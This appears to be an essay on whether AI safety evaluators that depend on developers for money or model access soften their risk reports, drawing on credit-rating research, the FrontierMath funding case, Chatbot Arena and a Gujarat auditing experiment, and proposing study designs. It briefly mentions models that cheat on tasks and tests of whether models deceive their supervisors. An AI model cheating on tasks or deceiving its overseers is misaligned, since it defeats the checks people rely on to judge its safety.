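A developer can also pay for the test itself. Epoch created FrontierMath from new, unpublished mathematics problems so that the answers couldn't be in models' training data. Fortune (2025) reports that models such as GPT-4 solved fewer than 2% of the problems, while OpenAI's o3 scored just over 25% when the company presented it on December 20, 2024. The public didn't learn until that day that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

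*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the first four versions of Epoch AI's paper had not mentioned the funding. Nobody had actively told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about it either. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* said that Epoch had got OpenAI's permission to announce the partnership just before o3, but had not then explained OpenAI's rights to own and see the data. Epoch promised to tell contributors and the public about such agreements from the outset.

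Access to the data may matter more than the money, because a developer that has seen the problems could train a model on them. No evidence emerged that OpenAI had done so. The Decoder reports that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score was accurate. He added that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on a separate set of problems, which it was still developing.

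The case therefore documents hidden funding, not an inflated score. Investors who bought bonds in 1975 could know that issuers paid S&P and discount its ratings accordingly, but until the day of the o3 announcement, people who read about FrontierMath had no reason to suspect that a developer had paid for it. Epoch still works for OpenAI and now lists the projects on its website, including an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026.

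### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. The site sends a user's prompt to two anonymous models, the user picks the better answer, and the site turns the votes into scores like chess ratings. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, says billions of dollars of investment now depend on such rankings.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a handful of developers could privately test several versions of a model on the Arena before release and withdraw scores they didn't like. The public didn't know about these tests. In the most extreme case they found, one developer tested 27 private versions before a release.

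This resembles rating shopping, because the published score can be too high even if every vote is honest. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring one will be rated about 20 points too high on average. In practice some versions are better, and a developer has a good reason to look for the best one. If the site scores the chosen version again using only fresh votes, this removes the inflation due to chance and keeps the real improvement.

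Arena's operators disputed several factual claims in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The paper put open-source models at 8.8% of the leaderboard, which implied that companies with closed models benefited most, but Arena says its official statistics showed 40.9% for open models. The share of open models affects who gained from the system, but not whether choosing the best of many private scores creates a bias. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operators thanked the researchers for their feedback and said they planned improvements as a result.

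### Bank supervisors, accountants and rating agencies

People in this debate have mostly compared AI evaluators to overseers other than rating agencies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likened embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects this comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its supervisor. Bak-Coleman sees the inspectors who work at nuclear plants as the model for embedded evaluators, but those inspectors also answer to a regulator.

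Gyges prefers to hold METR to the rules for accountants, who may not audit people they have close personal ties to. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks that under the accountants' rules METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Accountants are also a closer match than bank supervisors because companies choose and pay their auditors.

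Like rating agencies, AI evaluators may need the goodwill of the companies they judge. But donors fund METR, while issuers pay S&P, and AI evaluations have no common scale. The comparison is therefore more useful for asking how dependence might affect a report than for predicting the size of the effect.

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable to support enough evaluators, and that the leading AI companies should pay into a common assessment fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the first money. If the fund's managers chose the evaluators, no single developer could punish a critical report by withholding a fee, although the industry as a whole might still influence the managers. But the fund would not by itself give evaluators a right to see unreleased models, so a developer that disliked a report could keep paying into the fund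 and refuse that evaluator access to its next model.

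## Which credit-rating tests could work on AI evaluators

The tests finance researchers ran on rating agencies could in principle show whether AI evaluators write milder reports about developers that support them, but that work has barely begun. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) calls for research into when, why and how outside interests sway independent evaluators. Partly because real data on such questions are scarce, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) built a simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* in which language models play developers, funders and a regulator. They offer its results as hypotheses for others to test.

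Comparing reports requires a common scale, which AI evaluations lack. A simple scale could run from 1, for no sign of a dangerous ability, to 5, for clear evidence of one. An evaluator softens a report if it gives a lower grade than its own evidence supports.

| Design | Example from credit ratings | Prospects for AI evaluators now |
|---|---|---|
| Change of payer | S&P in 1974 | Poor for measuring bias, but one event could measure the effect of access |
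| Two ratings of the same borrower | S&P and Egan-Jones | Good for released models |
| Later outcomes | Defaults and frauds | Poor with incidents, fair with repeat tests of the same version |
| Pressure of different size | Loans that cost more after a downgrade | Fair once evaluators report numbers against fixed thresholds |
| Arrival of an independent rater | Egan-Jones starting to cover a company | Poor |
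| Published and unpublished ratings | Private letter ratings | Fair, but for a narrower question |

### Access and dependence pull in opposite directions

Evaluators with better access usually find more. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected higher scores with more elicitation (finding prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance). For its review of GPT-5.6 Sol a year later, METR got the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

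But a developer that grants access can also withdraw it, so an evaluator that wants to keep it may soften its report. Suppose a model deserves a grade of 4. A team with ordinary access misses enough to grade it one step too low, and dependence on the developer lowers any team's grade by another step.

| | Doesn't depend on the developer | Depends on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access | 3 | 2 |
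| Privileged access | 4 | 3 |

The easiest comparison is between a team inside the developer's offices and a university group that pays the normal price to test the released model. Both give the model a 3. The embedded team's access added one grade and its bias took one off, so it appears unbiased. If access had added two grades, the embedded team would look stricter than the university group.

Rating agencies have a milder version of this problem because a regulator could replace the fees that issuers pay them without affecting the confidential documents that issuers supply. An AI developer can withdraw an evaluator's access to its models, so replacing the developer's money doesn't end the evaluator's dependence. A legal right to inspect models would end it, and the evaluator would still get the information, but few evaluators have anything like that right.

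Researchers can get around differences in access in two ways. They can compare evaluators that all have ordinary access to a released model, when only some of them hope for privileged access to the same developer's next one. Or they can give a second team the evidence that an embedded team collected and ask it to assign its own grade. The second method removes any difference in access because both teams judge the same evidence, but it can't detect an evaluator that favored a developer by not running tests that might have produced unfavorable results.

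Better access can also lower a risk grade without any bias by the evaluator. Some of what OpenAI showed METR about GPT-5.6 Sol was reassuring, and an outsider who hadn't seen it might reasonably have been more worried.

Sometimes an evaluator gets too little access to reach any verdict. On December 4, 2026, less than three weeks after announcing its pilot inside OpenAI, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent a definitive finding. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

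The dispute shows that an evaluator can criticise a developer while working in its offices. It also complicates counting grades. If researchers record "we couldn't tell" as a low grade, supported evaluators will look too mild. If they leave such cases out, they may lose the models that a developer had most reason to hide. They should record insufficient evidence as a separate result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* also recommends that regulators accept this result, so that a developer can't get a pass by withholding information.

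### Keeping the test the same

S&P and Egan-Jones rate the same company even if their methods differ, but two AI evaluators can easily test different versions of a model under the same name. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as launch candidates. If one team tests an early checkpoint and another tests the final model, a gap between their grades may come from the training in between.

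Whether a model's safeguards are on matters just as much. A model that refuses every request to write an attack program will get a low grade for hacking, while the same model with its safeguards off may get a high one. Both grades can be right, because the first measures what an ordinary user can get from the model and the second measures what the model is able to do. Developers can give supported evaluators a version without safeguards, and that alone could make them look stricter.

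Prompting is harder to match. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that computers can compare. Most of the scores developers reported were above the median score across a range of plausible prompts. A developer can produce this pattern without cheating, by reporting the prompt that worked best during development. OpenAI gave METR a guide for outside assessors on setting up GPT-5.6 Sol, and a team without such a guide might get worse performance from the model. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

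Researchers can't assemble good pairs of evaluations by collecting scores from old reports. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Twenty-two took at least some of their comparison scores from other reports, and only eight reran the competing models under the same set-up. A fair test of evaluators would give both teams the same version of the model, the same safeguards, equal limits on time and computing, and access to any advice from the developer.

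### Two reports on one model

Sometimes several evaluators have tested the same model. OpenAI's answer to the Future of Life Institute lists five outside assessors for o3: the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. But all five had early access, so none was strictly independent of OpenAI. OpenAI says it lets outside teams apply their own methods to a particular risk area. A report on hacking and a report on deception can't be paired for comparison, even if they cover the same model.

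A joint test doesn't help either, because when two evaluators agree on a single report, there is no difference between their findings to measure. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) cites a joint test that the US and UK institutes carried out before a model's release in 2024.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models (OpenAI, 2025). This is useful because each company had also tested its own models, so in principle each model had one assessment from its maker and one from a rival. But the rival isn't neutral, since it might want to embarrass a competitor, or might be lenient because that competitor is about to report on the rival's models. The exercise shows that two organisations can test each other's released models, but readers couldn't tell from a gap between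 their reports which of them was biased.

An evaluator without ties to any developer may also be biased, since donors who fear catastrophe could make it too harsh. As with Egan-Jones, a constant bias would distort the comparison less if researchers tested how the gap between its ratings and those of a tied evaluator changes with the strength of the tie to each developer, instead of relying on the gap's average size.

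This is the most promising design for released models, because both teams can have the same access and a second evaluator can start without the developer's permission. However, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Open-weight models avoid part of this problem, since a developer can't take back a file that someone has already downloaded.

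### Events that changed an evaluator's position

S&P's switch in 1974 would have an AI counterpart if one evaluator began or stopped taking a developer's support while a second evaluator, whose relationship with the developer didn't change, tested the same models throughout. Several events in 2026 come close to this.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What changed for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI announces that it is buying Promptfoo | Its owner |
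| September to October | The US government asks developers to hold back models from the UK AI Security Institute | Access before release |
| October | METR staff begin work inside Anthropic | Access, and the risk of losing it |
| November | OpenAI signs agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | Access, and the risk of losing it |

The British case is the cleanest test because the institute lost access for a reason unrelated to its findings. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a White House office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. The request also seemed to affect Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched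 on September 22, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. By October 11 the US government had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

METR tested Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic, so at least one of these models has a report by an evaluator that kept its access. Researchers could ask the institute to test all four models now that they have been released. They could then compare the gap between its findings and METR's with the gap for earlier models that both had seen before release. With four models at most, this comparison could detect only a very large effect. It would also measure the effect of access rather than dependence, because the institute presumably still wanted its access back and had as much reason as before to stay on good terms with the developers. An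 estimate of what early access adds would still help to interpret every other comparison.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) reports that Promptfoo began in 2024 as open-source software for testing prompts and models and later gained a commercial version. Customers use it to look for weaknesses in applications built on language models. OpenAI (2026) said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents. Researchers could run the last version from before the acquisition and a later version on the same fixed set of models from OpenAI and its rivals. If the later version found fewer faults only in OpenAI's models, the software would have changed in OpenAI's favour.

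This comparison would cost little and would hold the models constant. But OpenAI's engineers might have removed false alarms they recognised from experience with their own models, so researchers would have to inspect the tests that changed. The comparison also concerns software under a new owner, which is quite different from a nonprofit's written report on a developer that lends it computing power.

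The events of October and November changed too much at once to test whether METR softens its reports on Anthropic. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes an arrangement that lets METR learn far more about Anthropic than before and also gives it far more to lose. A harsher next report wouldn't rule out softening, because better information could have outweighed it. A milder report wouldn't prove softening either, because METR may have seen good safety work that outsiders had missed.

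A possible sale can affect an evaluator even if it never happens. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator's owners might hope for such an offer long before anyone announces a deal, so the pressure may start before the purchase.

### When the developer fixes the problem

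Rating researchers could wait to see which companies defaulted. Researchers studying AI evaluators could similarly wait for serious incidents and check which evaluator had warned of them. But if a developer acts on a good warning and prevents the incident, the warning may look like a false alarm.

Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models and warns that 20 are dangerous. If the developers did nothing, 10 of those 20 would cause a serious incident, and so would 8 of the other 80. The developers act on the warnings and prevent 8 of those 10 incidents.

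| | Models | Incidents without fixes | Incidents after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator gave a warning | 20 | 10 (50%) | 2 (10%) |
| Evaluator gave no warning | 80 | 8 (10%) | 8 (10%) |

An AI evaluator's excellent warnings can look worthless when judged by incident rates, because acting on a warning can prevent the incident it predicted. Credit rating downgrades, if anything, tend to make the predicted default more likely, because they can raise a weak company's borrowing costs.

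This distortion may affect supported evaluators most. OpenAI says its own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's assessment and will use the findings to make safety improvements. An outsider whose report the developer ignores could have a better record of predicting incidents than an insider whose report led to fixes.

Incidents are more informative about models that evaluators called safe, because developers have little reason to fix problems that nobody reported. If supported evaluators soften their reports, the models they pass should cause more incidents than the models that independent evaluators pass. This test resembles comparing default rates among bonds with the same grade. But popular models have more chances to cause incidents, and developers with many supported evaluators may also have the most users. Researchers would have to compare incidents per user or per task,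 and few developers publish the figures needed.

It would be better to test the original version again later. If the developer or evaluator kept the exact version behind the first report, a new team could examine it a year later with stronger methods, even if the developer had since fixed problems in newer versions. The new team will probably find abilities that every earlier evaluator missed, so the test is whether supported evaluators missed more of them than independent ones did on models of the same age. Open-weight models are the obvious place to begin, since their original files remain available.

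### Verdicts that cost the developer more

An evaluator may depend on some developers more than others, as a rating agency does on its clients. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 public evaluation reports, 12 from partnerships with developers and 3 that involved no company. Comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of partnership, because all three independent reports cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, and none of the partnership reports do. Any difference could also come from the models or from how METR views Chinese developers.

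Safety thresholds more closely resemble the loan contracts that Herpfer and Maturana studied, in which only some downgrades cost the borrower money. Some AI developers promise extra safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of danger. A small increase in measured danger is expensive for the developer if the model is just below that level, but makes little difference otherwise. If evaluators soften reports to spare developers that expense, an unusual number of results should fall just short of the threshold.

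Checking whether results bunch just below a threshold doesn't require a second evaluator, but it does require many numerical results and a fixed threshold. METR's judgment that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold was a written argument rather than a numerical score. Results could also bunch when evaluators report honestly, because a developer might limit a model's abilities to keep it under the threshold. A second team could distinguish the two explanations by repeating the tests. It would find the same results just below the threshold if developers were responsible, but some results above it if evaluators were softening their reports.

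The pressure may also vary over time. Herpfer and Maturana found that agencies were less likely to downgrade a company when its loan was close to maturity, when it may be most likely to need a new loan and another rating. Transluce starts six weeks of work at OpenAI in December 2026, and the two intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027, on terms not yet settled. Researchers could compare the reports that evaluators write just before and just after agreeing a new contract with the same developer, which would hold the evaluator and developer constant, but they would need dozens of such contracts.

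### An outside check and an unpublished report

S&P's ratings became more responsive after Egan-Jones began to cover the same companies. An AI evaluator might likewise take more care if it expects an independent team to repeat its work. Releasing a model creates a similar check, because outsiders can then test it. If so, we would expect evaluators to soften their reports less for models that are about to be released than for models that will stay inside the company.

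This would be hard to test with today's reports. Internal models are often newer and more capable than released ones, so an honest evaluator might grade them more harshly. Transluce's agreement also bars it from publishing any results about internal models. Independent testers choose what to examine, and probably favour models that already worry people. Only 8 of the 40 reports in *The novelty exposed* included any third-party evaluation, so researchers could study few cases in which a third-party evaluator arrived. They could learn more by telling a random half of evaluators in advance that another team will repeat their tests.

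Comparing unpublished reports with their public versions would be a more direct test. For its report on four developers in early 2026, METR first wrote a private report for each company and then a public version. Transluce's work at OpenAI will also produce a complete version and a public one. A reader who saw both versions could grade each. The evaluator, the model and the evidence would be the same, so differences in access couldn't explain a gap between the grades.

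A public report could still be milder than the private one because redactions removed the best evidence. Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in another way. The reader could check for this by grading a third version, the private report with only the confidential passages removed. Any remaining difference between that version and the public report would come from how the evaluator chose to write the public one.

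Comparing the private and published versions of a report can't detect softening that affects both. An evaluator that wants to keep its access may flatter the developer in private too, or it may be blunter in private because that helps the developer without embarrassing it. Private credit ratings seem more generous than published ones, since the client uses them to satisfy a regulator, but a private AI report has no such use and could well be harsher. A grading exercise would need only a few trusted readers and the evaluators' consent, so it could start soon, though METR's exercise would supply just four pairs.

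### How many models a study needs

Random differences between evaluators can hide a small bias unless researchers have enough pairs. Suppose they want to detect an average gap of 0.2 of a grade. They accept a 5% risk of finding a gap by chance when none exists, and they want an 80% chance of finding one that does, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of pairs they need is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / 0.2² ≈ 196 × σ²

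where σ is the standard deviation of the paired difference, meaning how much the gap typically varies from model to model. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A before-and-after comparison subtracts one average gap from another, and both averages contain random error, so it needs twice as many pairs in each period.

| Standard deviation of the gap | Pairs for a single comparison | Pairs in each period, before and after |
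|---|---|---|
| 0.5 of a grade | 49 | 98 |
| 1 grade | 196 | 392 |

Halving the standard deviation of the differences between evaluators cuts the number of comparisons needed to a quarter, so matching versions, prompts and safeguards greatly reduces the testing needed and also removes bias. The differences between S&P and Egan-Jones ratings have a standard deviation of about two notches, or two thirds of a full category, even though the two agencies share a scale and have rated companies for decades. AI evaluators with no common scale would probably differ more at first.

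Far fewer models are available than these numbers require. METR's list has 15 reports over three and a half years, nine of them from 2025, the busiest year. Even if a second evaluator reported on the same questions for nine models a year, reaching 49 pairs would take more than five years. The o3 assessments and the exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic would add only a few models, and they don't provide clean pairs of one supported and one independent report.

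The partnership and independent reports in METR's list are too few to settle the question either. If grades vary between reports with a standard deviation of one grade, comparing 12 reports with 3 has 80% power only to detect a difference of about 1.8 grades or more, which is close to the gap between a 4 and a 2 on a five-grade scale.

Researchers can get more pairs by asking several questions about each model, such as whether it can break into a network, help to make a weapon or deceive its supervisors. But two evaluators that disagree about a model on one question will tend to disagree about it on others, so the study needs more pairs in total. With five questions per model and a correlation of 0.2 between the gaps on different questions, the number of pairs needed rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2, or 1.8. A study that needed 49 unrelated pairs would then need about 88, which would take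 18 models.

### A study that researchers could run now

The most feasible study would have two evaluators with opposite ties test released models, which doesn't require the developers' permission. Evaluator A works with developer X and hopes to continue, but has no relationship with developer Y. Evaluator B works with Y and not with X. Both test the same nine models from each developer on five questions, at the normal price and with the same limits on time and computing.

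The table shows invented average grades. Y's models are a little more dangerous than X's, A is half a grade stricter than B with everyone, and each evaluator takes 0.2 off the grades of its partner's models.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Untied evaluator minus tied one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer X's models (tied to A) | 3.3 | 3.0 | −0.3 |
| Developer Y's models (tied to B) | 3.9 | 3.2 | +0.7 |
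| Average | | | +0.2 |

The average gap between the tied and untied evaluators' grades gives the softening exactly. Each model's true danger cancels out because both evaluators test it. A's strictness cancels out because A is the tied evaluator for half the models and the untied one for the other half, so neither evaluator has to be neutral. The design needs no more pairs than a simple paired comparison, so 18 models would be enough if the standard deviation of the gap is about half a grade.

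Suitable evaluators may be hard to find, since METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. A university group with no ties could replace evaluator B, but then only one side of the comparison could be softened. That version would need as many pairs for each developer as a before-and-after study needs in each period.

A may also have learned from its work inside X how to get the most out of X's models. It would then find more in them than B does, which could hide its leniency. A neutral laboratory could remove this advantage by running every test and giving both evaluators the same logs to grade. Comparing these grades with those from the evaluators' own tests would show how much of any gap comes from testing and how much from judgment.

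Evaluators who know they are being studied for bias will take more care than usual to be impartial, so the result would probably understate how much they normally soften their findings. A third team could reduce this problem by repeating tests from the evaluators' regular reports on released models, without telling the evaluators.

The ties would still not be random. A may work with X because it sincerely thinks well of X's safety work, just as a company may hire the rating agency that views it most favorably. Only assigning evaluators at random would rule out that explanation.

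### Random assignment in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested randomly assigning pollution auditors to plants in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant chose and paid. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, which was less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors evidently skipped some of them.

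The experiment covered 473 plants for two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
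- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a violating plant as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs most.

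Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found the same improvement when plants no longer chose and paid their auditors, so the new system hadn't just attracted more honest auditors. This is much stronger evidence that incentives bias reports than anything in the research on credit ratings, where nobody could assign the payer at random.

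The experiment can't show which part of the new system produced the results, because every plant in that system got all the parts. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeated readings, for example, a plant could still bribe an assigned auditor. They have some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year, but it doesn't come from random assignment.

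A similar system for AI evaluators would need a common fund that pays a fixed fee, chooses evaluators at random from a qualified list, and pays other teams to repeat some of the tests. Repeating a test is in one respect easier than in Gujarat, because a saved version of a model doesn't change in ten days as a factory's emissions do. Paying for accuracy is also compatible with the rule in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that evaluators should avoid payments from the developer that depend on the outcome. The money would come from the fund, and it wouldn't depend on whether the report was harsh or mild.

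Other features of the experiment transfer less well to AI. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, while most developers can turn an evaluator away. Pollution readings have standard units. The state also had dozens of competent audit firms, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that new AI evaluators need time to learn each developer's systems. Random assignment would therefore work best at first for released models, which any qualified team can start testing without the developer's help. For unreleased models, developers would have to agree in advance to accept whichever team the fund chose.

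### Records to keep

Evaluators could make later studies possible by keeping records from now on, even if nobody has yet agreed to random assignment. Transluce already plans to keep records of its requests for access.

| Record | What researchers could check with it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, with safeguards on or off | Whether two teams tested the same thing |
| Prompts, tools, hours and computing used | Whether one team tried harder |
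| Access requested, granted and refused | How access affects findings |
| Money, free computing and contracts from each developer, with dates | Whether reports change with the size or timing of support |
| Who chose the evaluator, and from which candidates | Whether developers pick lenient evaluators |
| A grade with a fixed date, from before the developer sees the draft | Whether the developer's review softens the report |
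| Evaluations that ended without a public report | Whether bad results disappear |
| Full logs of the tests | Whether a second reader reaches the same grade |

Evaluators would need to record their grade before the developer's review, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. They could deposit confidential records with a third party that releases them to researchers after a fixed period, when the model's secrets are worth less. Griffin and colleagues used records of this kind from Moody's and S&P, including the outputs of the agencies' own models, to compare what the agencies had calculated with what they published.
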